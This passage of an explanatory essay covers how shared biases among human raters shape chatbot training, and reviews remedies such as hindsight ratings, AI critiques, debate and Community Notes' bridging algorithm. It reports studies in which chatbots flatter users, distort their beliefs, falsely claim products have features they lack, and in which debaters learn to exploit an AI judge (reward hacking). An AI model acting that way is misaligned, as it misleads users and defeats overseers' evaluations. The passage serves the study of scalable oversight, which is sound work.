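| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Style clearly affected the votes but didn't fully explain them, since the top model stayed first. The two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, had ranked high in large part because of their presentation.

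The adjustment can remove real differences in quality along with the effect of length. Because each model has its own β, the length coefficient depends on whether a given model wins more often when its answer is unusually long compared with its rival's. That could happen because voters like length, or because the model's longer answers contain more useful content. LMSYS gives the example of step-by-step reasoning, which makes an answer both longer and better. It acknowledges that its analysis is only observational and hopes to run randomized trials of length and formatting.

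The adjustment can also remove too little, because it covers only length and formatting. With it, the experimental Llama 4 fell from second place to fifth, still far above the public version's 32nd. Arena later tested an extended adjustment that included emojis and tone, as classified by an AI model. The experimental Llama 4 and Grok-3 dropped in rank, while Claude 3.7, with its more subdued style, rose. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time, probably because some users had asked the chatbot to insult them.

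Neither version adjusts for Arena voters' lean toward agreement, which is much harder to measure than length.

According to *RSI Arena* (2026), Arena has shown the style-adjusted ranking by default since May 2025. The same study fitted the adjustment formula to its own votes and got length coefficients of 0.17 and 0.39 in two stages, compared with Arena's 0.249. The 0.17 estimate was too uncertain to rule out no effect, but the 0.39 estimate suggests that new voters also prefer longer responses. The adjustment doesn't change the votes, so a developer who trains on them without a correction will still reward length.

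### How users rated conversations that could mislead them

Outsiders know little about how chatbots behave across hundreds of millions of users, as *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) points out. Developers can look at real conversations, and Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied a large number of them from Anthropic's Claude. They looked for conversations that could do one of three things:

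- distort the user's beliefs, for example by confirming that the government is spying on them;
- replace the user's moral judgment, for example by declaring a partner "toxic";
- take over personal decisions, for example by writing every message in a romance.

The AI model Claude Opus 4.5 rated each risk as none, mild, moderate or severe. Severe cases were rare in 1.5 million conversations from one week of December 2025. The most common severe risk, distortion of beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, which would be about 76,000 a day for a chatbot with 100 million daily conversations.

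The researchers then applied the same method to more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For all three kinds of risk, conversations with a moderate or severe risk had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. OpenAI had added this same type of feedback to GPT-4o's training.

The result is good evidence that these ratings don't work as a warning of risky behavior. If users generally noticed and disliked such behavior, they should have rated the flagged conversations lower. It is much weaker evidence that users preferred those conversations because of the risky behavior, since nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer, and the data include only people who chose to leave a rating. The pattern held across topics, so it isn't simply a result of people rating personal conversations more generously than coding sessions.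 But people who confide in a chatbot at length may like it more to begin with. Some may also have been well served, since the researchers measured the potential for harm rather than actual harm, and accepting help with a difficult message isn't necessarily a mistake.

The classifier's ratings were the only answer key. In validation, more than 95% of them were within one level of a human's rating. That is a lenient standard on a four-level scale, because a one-level error can turn a mild case into a moderate one and so decide whether the conversation is flagged.

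Sharma, McCain and colleagues also tested whether a preference model like those used in training would discourage this behavior. They wrote 360 artificial prompts that invited it, sampled up to 32 answers to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and selected the one the preference model scored highest. This didn't substantially change the share of risky answers. Anthropic had trained the preference model to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers, and it didn't show the strong preference that users' ratings might suggest. But it was close to indifferent, like the Community Alignment annotators, so training on its scores alone probably wouldn't fix the problem.

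A small number of conversations contained signs that the harm had actually happened. Among these, ratings were above average when users seemed to have adopted a false belief, but well below average when they had acted against their own values, for example by sending a message that Claude had drafted and then regretting it. Part of this difference comes from the method, because the classifier found these cases through remarks such as "you've opened my eyes" and "I regretted it instantly", and someone who has just expressed regret is unlikely to click thumbs-up. Still, the researchers offer a plausible explanation, which is that people who send a bad message often find out from the reply, while people who come to believe in a conspiracy may never learn that they were wrong.

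## Evaluators who are given more information

Someone who rates a message as soon as Claude has drafted it can't know how the recipient will reply. If evaluators share an error because they all lack such information, giving them more information should help, but adding more evaluators wouldn't. Researchers have tried showing evaluators the outcome of an answer, a list of its possible faults, or an argument for the opposite answer. They have also compared specialists with lay readers.

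### Ratings given after the consequences

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) used a shopping chatbot to test the effect of knowing the outcome. They trained two versions of Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, with a larger AI model playing the customer. One version learned from judgments the simulated customer made right after choosing a product, and the other from judgments made after the customer found out whether the product met its requirement.

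The researchers then recruited 200 people and gave each one of the two chatbots. Each person had a requirement, such as 8K resolution, and a product list that omitted this feature, so they had to ask the chatbot about it. They decided whether to buy something and rated the chatbot from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether their product met the requirement, and participants gave a second rating.

| | Chatbot trained on immediate judgments | Chatbot trained on judgments in hindsight |
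|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating in hindsight | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Realized benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share of users with regrets | 64% | 23% |

Realized benefit is 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying an unsuitable product. For a suitable product, it is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so the best possible score is 1.

These held-out evaluators first rated the two chatbots about the same, with a difference of 0.05 points and a margin of error of about 0.3. In hindsight, they rated the worse chatbot a full point below the better one. The same people rated the same conversations both times, and their ratings of the better chatbot hardly changed, so the new information almost certainly caused the drop in the worse chatbot's ratings.

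Rating a response after seeing the outcome corrects misplaced optimism. An immediate rating depends on what the user expects to happen, and the chatbot can raise those expectations. In one example, a model trained on immediate ratings claimed that two products had 8K resolution when neither did.

The participants still didn't see everything. People who bought nothing got no new information, so anyone the chatbot had talked out of a good purchase had no reason to lower their rating. Buyers learned whether their product was suitable, but not whether they could have paid less for another one.

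Real consequences can also take months and hurt people, so Liang and colleagues simulate them for training. They argue that a chatbot can't gain by distorting the simulated outcome, because the simulation doesn't depend on what the chatbot told the user. That removes one incentive to mislead, but the simulation can still be wrong. If the simulated outcomes make a product look better than it is, training will favor steering people toward it. In the shop, a table of features determines whether a purchase was a mistake, but simulating how a friend will take a harsh message would be much harder. Hindsight also can't help when the user never learns the outcome.

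### Written critiques and their false alarms

A critique lists possible faults in an answer, and evaluators can use it without waiting for an outcome. It could correct a shared habit of approving whatever reads well. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) had labelers look for faults in summaries, with the source text in front of them and no time limit. For half the summaries, labelers also saw up to eight critiques written by an AI model. Some summaries contained a flaw that another labeler had planted and tried to hide.

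Labelers found the planted flaw 27% of the time on their own and 45% of the time with the critiques. The critiques showed labelers where to look but gave them no new evidence, since they already had the full text. The critiques also lowered the average rating of summaries written by the AI model from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7.

The people who had planted the flaws also judged whether the labelers' other complaints were valid. About 71% were valid when labelers saw critiques and 73% when they didn't, so the critiques didn't make labelers noticeably less accurate. But labelers made more complaints when they saw critiques, and the figures imply that invalid complaints rose from roughly 0.2 to 0.4 per summary, while valid ones rose from 0.62 to 0.96.

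OpenAI later trained CriticGPT, a model that critiques computer code (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*). Contractors from the pool that supplied ChatGPT's training ratings inserted subtle bugs into programs ChatGPT had written. CriticGPT caught many more of these bugs than other contractors did when reviewing the code without its help. Those contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the programs, and took a median of about 50 minutes per review.

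McAleese and colleagues also took answers that one contractor had called flawless, most of which contained no code. A second contractor judging such answers without help rated them poorly only 6% of the time. When the critic had flagged a problem and the second contractor could read its critique, the rating fell substantially in 24% of cases. The second sample contained only answers that the critic had flagged, and there was no answer key, so contractors may have believed some false alarms. Still, the gap suggests that a second rater from the same pool misses many faults that they would acknowledge if someone pointed them out.

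CriticGPT raised more false alarms than people did, including invented bugs and trivial complaints. Contractors who worked with it removed some of these, so together they raised fewer than CriticGPT alone but more than contractors alone. Settings that made CriticGPT catch more real bugs also made it invent more bugs, and the researchers don't know which balance is best for training.

False alarms matter most when they follow a pattern. If a critic regularly flags an unusual but correct way of writing code as a mistake, training will discourage it, and new evaluators who use the same critic will approve of the result. McAleese and colleagues warn that critics may remove some human biases while introducing new consistent ones.

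The form of the help can also determine whether people catch the AI's mistakes. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), raters checked facts with several kinds of AI assistance. When they saw the AI's verdict with its confidence, or with its evidence and reasoning, they did worse than unaided raters on items the AI got wrong. There was no sign of this when they saw only the evidence, only search results or only a debate. It may therefore be safer to point evaluators to evidence without telling them what to conclude.

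### Debate about a passage the judge can't read

Critiques helped people who could already read the text or run the code. In a debate, two advisers argue for opposite answers, and the judge relies on them for evidence. Even if judges share a tendency to trust a confident adviser, the other adviser can point out what the confident one left out.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used questions about science fiction stories that the judges hadn't read. The advisers, mostly members of a university debating team, could show the judge short quotations, which the software marked as genuine. Some sessions were debates between advisers. Others, for comparison, had a single adviser, whom the researchers assigned the wrong answer half the time. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reports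 a similar experiment with AI advisers.

Two newer studies tested judges who might already hold false beliefs. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people with either mainstream or skeptical views about COVID-19 to judge specific claims about the disease. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran five experiments on little-known scientific and technological developments, with 507 people in total.

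| Study | Advisers | Judges' accuracy after debate | Judges' accuracy after a single adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | 84% | 74% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | 78% | 80% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | 88% | 78% |
| Rahman and colleagues | GPT-4o | 70% | 60% |
| Carro and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | 58% | 49% |

Debate worked best when judges lacked a fact that the advisers could prove. In the experiment by Khan and colleagues, people who saw only the question and the two possible answers were right 60% of the time, and debate raised this to 88%. In the human debates run by Michael and colleagues, judges saw an average of 3.5% of the story. When judges had a single adviser, 52% of their mistakes involved failing to get a crucial piece of evidence from an adviser who was defending the wrong answer.

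The advantage doesn't show an improvement over an ordinary chatbot, which is right more than half the time. Part of it may come simply from hearing both sides. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that other researchers have criticized the single adviser as a benchmark, and that one team's strongest comparison was a "double consultancy", in which two advisers argue for different answers without responding to each other.

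Khan and colleagues also tested advisers optimized for approval. One AI model generated several arguments, and another selected the one most likely to persuade a judge. When a single adviser's arguments were selected this way, AI judges became less accurate, because the selection helped arguments for wrong answers more than arguments for right ones. In debates, more persuasive advisers made the judges more accurate, including judges whose preferences hadn't guided the selection. If the same is true of people, debate could allow pressure for approval to reduce shared errors instead of causing them.

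The remedy depends on genuine quotations because without them, as Khan and colleagues point out, an adviser could invent a different story in which the wrong answer is correct, and the judge couldn't tell. Judges still make some errors when they have proof. Michael and colleagues attribute 29% of judges' mistakes in debates partly to advisers who appealed to a false intuition, and 38% partly to judges who overlooked a clear argument for the right answer. A new group of judges could easily have the same intuitions.

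The COVID-19 study gives mixed evidence on whether debate corrects such beliefs. Debate raised accuracy by about 7 points among both mainstream and skeptical judges, but among skeptics its 4.7-point advantage over a single adviser could have been due to chance. The study gives stronger evidence that debate keeps people who are already right from switching to a wrong answer. In 140 sessions, a single adviser argued for a wrong answer to someone who had started with the right one, and about half of these people changed their minds. Among mainstream judges, 8.6% of debate sessions ended with a switch from right to wrong, compared with 22.9% of single-adviser sessions.

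The newest results are weaker. Carro and colleagues chose participants so that about half started with a false general belief, such as that supersonic passenger aircraft never existed. The debaters had no hidden source to quote. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while the single adviser left it about the same. But the debate group had only about 90 people, so its final accuracy isn't clearly above the 50% expected from guessing. Its 9-point lead over the single-adviser group is also smaller than the margin of error of about 15 points. The improvement from before to after the debate is better established, though the researchers wrote the true and false statements themselves without having specialists check them.

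The same study tested whether combining judges helps. Majority votes were right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. The researchers describe this as one of the largest gains in the study, but individual judges in the same pooled data were right 61.3% of the time after the debate, so voting added very little. Weighting the votes by confidence raised their accuracy to 65.3%. Discussion among the judges afterwards made no difference.

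### Specialists and lay readers

Specialists may notice faults that lay evaluators don't, even in the same text. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025), 28 writers trained in Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programs and 516 college-educated general readers judged the same kind of fiction. Each comparison paired an excerpt by a trained writer with one by an AI model, both imitating a well-known author in at most 450 words. The readers didn't know which was which.

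When the researchers had only prompted the AI with instructions and examples, the reported odds ratios imply that MFA-trained readers judged the AI excerpt better written about 27% of the time, and general readers about 57%. If a developer had trained a model on the general readers' choices and tested it with more general readers, both sets of general readers would have rewarded writing that the MFA-trained readers mostly rejected.

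The general readers hardly agreed with one another about writing quality. Their agreement was 0.08 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.41 for the specialists. So the general readers' tastes were mostly individual, but their small shared preference for AI writing was still clear across hundreds of people.

The specialists weren't necessarily right, since literary quality has no correct answer to check against. They had also written the human excerpts, so they may have favored the habits of people with similar training, though nobody judged their own work. But after the researchers trained ChatGPT further on each author's complete works, specialists judged the AI excerpt better written 58% of the time, so they weren't simply favoring human work. General readers did so 70% of the time. Clichés explained part of the specialists' earlier dislike of recognizably AI-written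 text, which general readers didn't share. Chakrabarty and colleagues found that the further training removed many of these quirks.

Expertise was enough here because everything the readers needed was in a short excerpt. It may not be enough to judge a factual answer. A historian who has three minutes to judge an invented quotation from an unfamiliar book, and can't open the book, may share the lay reader's error. The historian may know the claim is unlikely, but would need the source to tell whether the quotation is real. The debate judges knew nothing about the stories but still chose the right answer 84% of the time, because someone had shown them the relevant lines.

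Evaluators with both expertise and access can also miss faults. The human reviewers compared with CriticGPT knew Python and could run the code. McAleese and colleagues attribute the reviewers' poor results mainly to short reviews, then to gaps in their knowledge of particular software libraries, then to the difficulty of the bugs. Recruiting specialists would help most with the gaps in knowledge. The lawyers who preferred longer documents may likewise have needed more time rather than more legal training.

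Longer answers with more references don't necessarily make evaluators better informed, because references help only if evaluators check them. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators treated dense answers with many references as better, whether or not the references were credible or relevant. When evaluators don't check references, training can teach a model to add ones that raise its ratings without improving its answers.

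### Critics and debaters built from the same model

Critics and debaters might also introduce a new shared error. If a developer builds them from the model under evaluation, they may miss whatever that model gets wrong. Saunders and colleagues used the same model to write the summaries and the critiques, and OpenAI trained CriticGPT and ChatGPT from the same checkpoint, a copy of a model saved during training.

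A critic can still find many errors despite this common origin. CriticGPT identified hundreds of errors in ChatGPT answers that people had rated "flawless". Saunders and colleagues found that larger models were better at criticizing their own summaries, even though those summaries were harder to fault. Recognizing a mistake can be easier than avoiding it, especially when the model can compare a summary with its source.

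But these results don't count errors that both models missed. The main detection tests also used flaws that people had planted, which may not resemble the model's own blind spots. If a model gives Jacob Zuma as the current president of South Africa, a critic built from it will probably make the same mistake. The evaluator may then take the lack of criticism as reassurance. Both studies used only OpenAI's models, so they don't show whether an unrelated critic would have caught more errors.

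Both critics also learned from the judgments of labelers in the same pool as the people they later assisted, so they may have learned to write critiques that these labelers find convincing. OpenAI tried to prevent this by training CriticGPT mostly on programs with inserted bugs, so that the person comparing critiques knew which bugs the critic should have found.

Assigning opposite sides in a debate forces two copies of a model to disagree, but it can't supply a fact that neither copy has. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Carro et al., 2026) found that debate helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

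Carro and colleagues also tested panels of AI judges. They gave the judges true or false beliefs about each topic, let them read a debate, and then had them discuss it. Discussion lowered the accuracy of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 from 50.9% to 48.1%, though the drop could be due to chance. In a panel of seven judges drawn from several models, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. Enlarging the panels from three to seven judges produced no reliable improvement. The judges in the mixed panels also had different personas, so the benefit may not come entirely from using different models.

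Human evaluators can become more alike too if they all read the same critique. Suppose labelers find a planted flaw 27% of the time on their own, as in the summary experiment, and their errors are independent. At least one of three would then find it 61% of the time. With shared critiques, each would find it 45% of the time, but if all three relied on those critiques completely, the group would also find it only 45% of the time. Real labelers fall somewhere between these extremes. A developer could reduce the problem by using different critics or by having some evaluators judge the answer before seeing any critique.

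*Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) reports that four people rated a conference paper 5, 5, 5 and 6 after reading the same detailed AI critique of it. The original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The shared critique may have drawn the ratings together, but with only four raters, the close agreement could also be due to chance.

Models can also learn to exploit the aid during training. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) studied debate in reinforcement learning from AI feedback, where an AI judge supplies the reward. The researchers think that, with current models and methods, debaters will learn to exploit the judge unless the developer restricts them. Capping arguments at 150 words or fewer prevented this in their experiments. But a short argument may not be enough to explain a subtle error, so the cap can also keep the judge from getting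 information it needs.

### The cost of informing evaluators

Critiques can add little time to an evaluation. In the summary experiment, labelers who received them took about as long as those who worked alone. Debates take longer, averaging about 11 minutes per task in the COVID-19 study, and Khan and colleagues used more than a thousand hours of annotators' time. Debate can still be faster than questioning a single adviser. In the experiment with human advisers, debates were 68% as long as sessions with one adviser, and judges were more accurate.

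At 11 minutes each, the 60,000 comparisons used to train each of OpenAI's 2019 summarizers would take 11,000 hours, while judging the 1,024 texts in the final evaluation once each would take about 190. At 50 minutes each, the time of an unaided code review, they would take 50,000 and about 850 hours. Many developers could give their held-out evaluators this much information even if they couldn't do the same for their training raters. The evaluators could then detect more of the problems that training had caused, but preventing them would still require better feedback during training.

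## Evaluators with different incentives

An evaluator who can open the source may still skip it if a quick approval pays just as well. Paying evaluators for correct verdicts removes that incentive, but they still can't report errors they don't see.

Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Biases*, tested whether larger bonuses reduce reasoning errors. They gave 1,236 college students in Nairobi problems that people often get wrong, with a maximum bonus of either $1.30 or $130. The larger bonus was more than the students' median monthly income. Students offered it spent about 40% longer on the problems, but in five of the six tasks they made errors about as often as students offered the smaller one. Even with the larger bonus, error rates ranged from 40% to 90%.

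The exception was the Cognitive Reflection Test, where people's first answer is often wrong but they can correct it by thinking again. Enke and colleagues suggest that high stakes make people rely less on intuition, but that some problems also need skills people don't have. Modest gains are possible in the other tasks, because the data rule out only improvements above 3 to 18 percentage points, depending on the task. Effort may also help more when an evaluator can look things up, although the readers in Wen and colleagues' experiment, who had the passage and a bonus for accuracy, still approved most of the trained models' wrong answers.

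Money helps even less when people don't realize they lack a fact. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, asked 33 people at MIT whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, along with similar questions about the other states. The most accurate fifth earned a $25 bonus, but most people still said Philadelphia was the capital, when it is Harrisburg.

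The scoring penalized false certainty. At 100% confidence, a correct answer earned 25 points and a wrong one lost 75, while at 60% confidence, a correct answer earned 9 and a wrong one lost 11. Someone who is 60% sure can therefore expect to gain 1 point by saying so and to lose 15 by claiming certainty. Despite this incentive to admit doubt, those who said yes about Philadelphia were roughly as confident as those who said no.

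### Paying for agreement

Paying raters for accuracy requires known correct answers, which developers don't have for most of what chatbots write. A common substitute is to reward raters for agreeing with each other, or to drop those who disagree with the others too often.

Suppose a rater is sure that an answer is wrong but expects 70% of the others to approve it. If the bonus depends on matching another rater, the rater expects a 70% chance of earning the bonus by approving the answer and only a 30% chance by rejecting it. The bonus therefore gives the rater a reason to approve the answer despite seeing the error.

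Screening can have the same effect even if everyone is honest. Suppose 60% of a pool approves any answer that sounds confident, and a quarter of the test answers are confident but wrong. Everyone judges the other answers correctly, apart from random errors each rater makes on 10% of all answers.

| Raters | Share of the pool | Agreement with the majority | Agreement with the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
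| Swayed by confidence | 60% | 90% | 70% |
| Not swayed | 40% | 70% | 90% |

A developer who drops every rater below 80% agreement with the majority will keep only the raters who are swayed by confidence. Applying the same cutoff to agreement with an answer key would keep only those who aren't swayed. Screening by majority agreement will also make the data seem better, because the remaining raters agree with each other more.

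Community Notes, a fact-checking system on the social network X, has used both kinds of rule. Users write short notes that add context to misleading posts, other users rate the notes as helpful or not, and an algorithm selects which notes to publish. *Birdwatch* (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022) describes an early version that excluded raters who had matched the algorithm's provisional verdicts less than 66% of the time. This rule, together with rules about the notes people had written, removed about half of the raters. The algorithm counted only ratings made before a verdict appeared, so raters couldn't copy the verdict, but they could still try to guess it.

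In September 2022, the platform also began to base the right to write notes on how often a person's ratings matched the final outcome. *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared ratings from before and after the change. The share of raters whose viewpoint put them in the majority rose from 58.4% to 63.1%. Among 1,202 people active in both periods, the correlation between how well a note fit their viewpoint and how they rated it fell from 0.79 to 0.53. Controversial posts also received relatively fewer notes.

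These changes would be expected if people in the minority had started to conform. But the lower correlation could also mean that people judged notes less by their politics, which would be an improvement. The arrival of new raters could also have contributed, though established raters shifted slightly more than newcomers. The rule applied to everyone, so there was no unaffected group for comparison.

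Alimohammadi and colleagues instead propose giving more weight to consistent raters, meaning those whose ratings stay close to what a model predicts from the note's general appeal and the rater's leniency and viewpoint. Someone can then regularly disagree with the majority without losing influence. The method predicted new ratings better than the platform's own method did. But a rater who reliably rewards flattery is also consistent, so the method doesn't correct a bias that everyone shares.

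### Uninvolved observers

Users have a personal reason to approve of a chatbot that takes their side, but someone who reads the conversation later doesn't. Similarly, psychologists have found that people tend to enjoy being flattered, while observers tend to see the flattery as a tactic.

To measure the difference for chatbots, researchers would need users and randomly chosen outsiders to rate the same conversations, and an independent check on the advice. The evidence is limited because the most relevant studies each provide only part of this comparison.

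In the conflict experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people who imagined themselves in a dilemma favored agreeable replies about as much as people discussing their own conflicts. Asking evaluators to put themselves in the user's place may therefore reproduce the user's bias. But nobody in those experiments rated the replies as an outsider.

Rehani and colleagues used outside readers, who easily recognized sycophancy. They rated chatbots instructed to be sycophantic 2.3 standard deviations higher on the sycophancy scale than chatbots instructed to challenge the user, and 1.6 higher in a second sample. Yet these readers' trust in a chatbot was almost unrelated to whether it ever disagreed with the user, so outsiders can notice uncritical agreement without trusting the chatbot less. The researchers leave the comparison with the users' own reactions to future work.

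*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a direct comparison. Participants decided how to split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a charity, after a text chat with either ChatGPT-5.5 or another participant. They rated the AI's advice 0.89 standard deviations higher in quality than the human advice, although they also noticed that the AI agreed with them more. In an AI model's classification of the transcripts, the chatbot affirmed what the person wanted to do in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers.

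The users and the outside reader broadly agreed about which adviser was more agreeable. But the outside reader didn't rate the quality of the advice, so the study doesn't show whether an observer would have liked the chatbot less. Users also had other reasons to prefer the chatbot, since it gave more facts and reasons and wrote an average of 525 words per conversation, compared with 65 for the human advisers.

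Observers may have their own biases. In *Observing flattery*, Chan and Sengupta argue that people who watch someone else receive a compliment spontaneously compare themselves with that person, even if the compliment seems sincere. An observer might therefore mark down praise that the user deserved. Using outsiders would plausibly remove one motive for approval, but nobody seems to know how many more errors they would catch.

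### Rewards for finding faults

A developer can also pay evaluators for each valid fault they report. This gives evaluators a reason to check fluent answers for errors, and it lets one person with evidence overrule a majority who liked the answer. If nine out of ten evaluators accept that Jacob Zuma is South Africa's president, the tenth needs only a recent source to show that they are wrong.

The payment has to discourage false complaints without discouraging valid ones. If a valid complaint earns B and a rejected one costs C, an evaluator expects to gain by complaining whenever the chance of being right is above C/(B + C). With no penalty, evaluators gain by reporting everything that looks slightly odd. With a reward of $10, they need to be more than 50% sure if the penalty is $10, and more than 75% sure if it is $30. With the higher penalty, many will not report faults they only suspect.

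False complaints become a bigger problem as models improve. Suppose an evaluator flags 80% of wrong answers and 9.6% of right ones. If 20% of a model's answers are wrong, 68% of the complaints are valid. If only 1% are wrong, 7.8% of the complaints are valid, because there are many more right answers to flag by mistake.

The last example has the same numbers as a problem in the Nairobi experiment that asked how likely a woman with a positive mammogram is to have cancer. People usually guess far too high, and the $130 bonus didn't clearly help. A developer who trusts complaints without checking them could make the same mistake.

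The people who check complaints also have to be free of the bias. If they too like confident answers, they will reject valid complaints about those answers, and evaluators who lose money on each rejected complaint will stop complaining. Debate at least assigns someone to rebut false complaints, but the judge can still share the bias.

Community Notes has a similar difficulty. Contributors lose the right to submit notes if at least three of their last five are ultimately rated "not helpful". This discourages careless accusations, but other users decide the ratings. Research cited by Alimohammadi and colleagues also finds that contributors are more likely to challenge posts from the opposing political side. People who look for faults in AI answers may likewise look hardest in those they already dislike.

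### Answers that are more popular than people expect

The people who said no to the Philadelphia question mostly expected to be in the minority, while those who said yes expected almost everyone to agree with them. Prelec and colleagues use this difference to find the right answer without knowing who the experts are. They ask each person for an answer and a prediction of how others will answer. Their "surprisingly popular" rule picks the answer that more people gave than the group predicted.

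Suppose that 60% of people say Philadelphia is the capital when it isn't, and that 90% would say so if it were. People know both figures, but not which situation they are in. Someone who thinks there is a probability q that Philadelphia is the capital will predict that

60% + q × 30%

of people say yes. If q is 0.5, the prediction is 75%. The average prediction will be above 60% unless everyone is certain that Philadelphia isn't the capital. Since only 60% actually say yes, "no" is more popular than predicted, and the rule picks it.

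Weighting votes by confidence can't replace asking people to predict how others will vote. Prelec and colleagues show this with a model of two questions, whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania (it isn't) and whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina (it is). In the model, the votes and confidence are the same for both questions, and only the predictions differ.

| In the model | Philadelphia | Columbia |
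|---|---|---|
| People who say yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those who say yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those who say no | 83% | 83% |
| Average prediction of yes answers | 81% | 42% |
| Answer the rule picks | No | Yes |

The proof that the rule works assumes a very large group of people who reason perfectly from their evidence and report their answers and predictions honestly. It also assumes that they know how the votes would split if each answer were true, and that each person's evidence is independent of everyone else's given the true answer. The rule can tolerate some departures from these assumptions. For example, if people find the prediction too hard and guess 50%, the result moves toward an ordinary majority vote.

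In tests on 490 questions, the rule made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting. The reduction was 48% for state capitals but only 14% for general knowledge, where people usually predicted a nearly even split. A test with art professionals shows how voting can amplify a shared bias. For a work worth $100,000, a typical professional had a 30% chance of valuing it above $30,000, but a majority of the panel did so only 10% of the time. Expensive works are rare, so each professional leaned toward a low price, and the vote counted this shared reason once for each of them. The rule corrected this by accepting a high valuation once about 25% of the panel voted for it.

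These questions weren't about AI answers that training had made persuasive, and the rule could fail on those in two ways. First, if nobody notices an error, there is no informed minority to find. Second, people may underestimate how much a confident tone sways others. If they predict that 60% will approve a wrong answer and 75% do, the rule will count that answer as correct.

The same idea can provide a way to pay raters without an answer key. The Bayesian truth serum, an earlier method of Prelec's, pays people partly for accurate predictions and partly according to

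log(actual share of an answer / predicted share).

With the average predictions in the table, answering no to the Philadelphia question scores log(33/19), or about 0.55, and answering yes scores log(67/81), or about −0.19. The informed minority earns more, whereas a bonus for matching other raters would have favored the majority.

### Approval from people who usually disagree

Community Notes combines ratings in a different way, which researchers call bridging. In the version that Wojcik and colleagues describe, the algorithm predicts user u's rating of note n as

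predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n.

Here μ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, i_u is the user's leniency and i_n is the note's appeal across viewpoints. The factors f_u and f_n place the user and the note on a scale of viewpoints, which the algorithm infers from the ratings alone. If both are on the same side, the product of f_u and f_n is positive and raises the predicted rating. The platform publishes a note if i_n is at least 0.40.

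The algorithm finds these numbers by minimizing the squared prediction errors plus a penalty for large values. The penalty is five times as heavy on μ, i_u and i_n as on the factors, so the algorithm attributes ratings to viewpoint as far as it can. *Rescuing Counterspeech* (2024) explains that approval from one side then produces a large f_n and a small i_n, while approval from both sides produces a high i_n.

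The table shows the effect for two camps when 80% of the raters belong to camp A. It leaves out the penalties, and without them i_n depends on the midpoint between the camps.

| Item | Camp A approves | Camp B approves | All votes | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan note | 90% | 10% | 74% | 50% |
| Useful note | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Flattering wrong answer | 85% | 85% | 85% | 85% |

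The partisan note beats the useful one in a simple vote but loses under bridging. The flattering wrong answer wins either way. To see why, take the earlier rating model, leave out individual error and add a term for slant:

rating = quality + b × assertiveness + v × slant,

where v is +1 in one camp and −1 in the other. The last term has the same form as f_u × f_n, so the algorithm attributes it to viewpoint. Quality and b × assertiveness are the same for every rater, so both become part of i_n, and nothing in the ratings can separate them. Adding more camps won't help if they all have the same b. If b is 0.1 in one camp and 0.5 in the other, an effect of roughly 0.3 remains.

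Bridging between Chatbot Arena's voters and Anthropic's crowdworkers would therefore do little to reduce their similar lean toward agreement. Replacing the crowdworkers with the Community Alignment annotators, who hardly had that lean, might cut it by about half.

The algorithm can also miss a bias that divides people along a less important line, because it uses a single scale of viewpoints. Wojcik and colleagues found that adding a second scale hardly improved its predictions. According to *Two Fault Lines* (2026), the platform now runs several additional models for particular topics and groups, but each still uses one scale.

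Bridging seems to select better notes than a simple vote. In a survey by Wojcik and colleagues, who worked at Twitter (now X), people who saw notes chosen by bridging were 41% less likely to agree with a misleading post than people who saw no note. The reduction was 22% for notes that at least 84% of raters had called helpful. Republicans in particular found the bridging notes more helpful. However, the team had used this survey to choose the algorithm, which may have inflated the result. A later survey with new notes found a 26% reduction.

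People can also fake agreement between camps. *Gaming Consensus* estimates that coordinated users could have pushed up to 10.7% of lower-quality notes over the threshold with fewer than 10 ratings each. The researchers have since added protections to the system.

### A test with planted errors

A developer can measure how much a new pool of evaluators adds by planting errors in a set of answers (200, for example), giving the same answers to both pools, and recording each pool's majority verdict.

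| | New pool approves | New pool rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training pool approves | 48 | 32 | 80 |
| Training pool rejects | 12 | 108 | 120 |
| Total | 60 | 140 | 200 |

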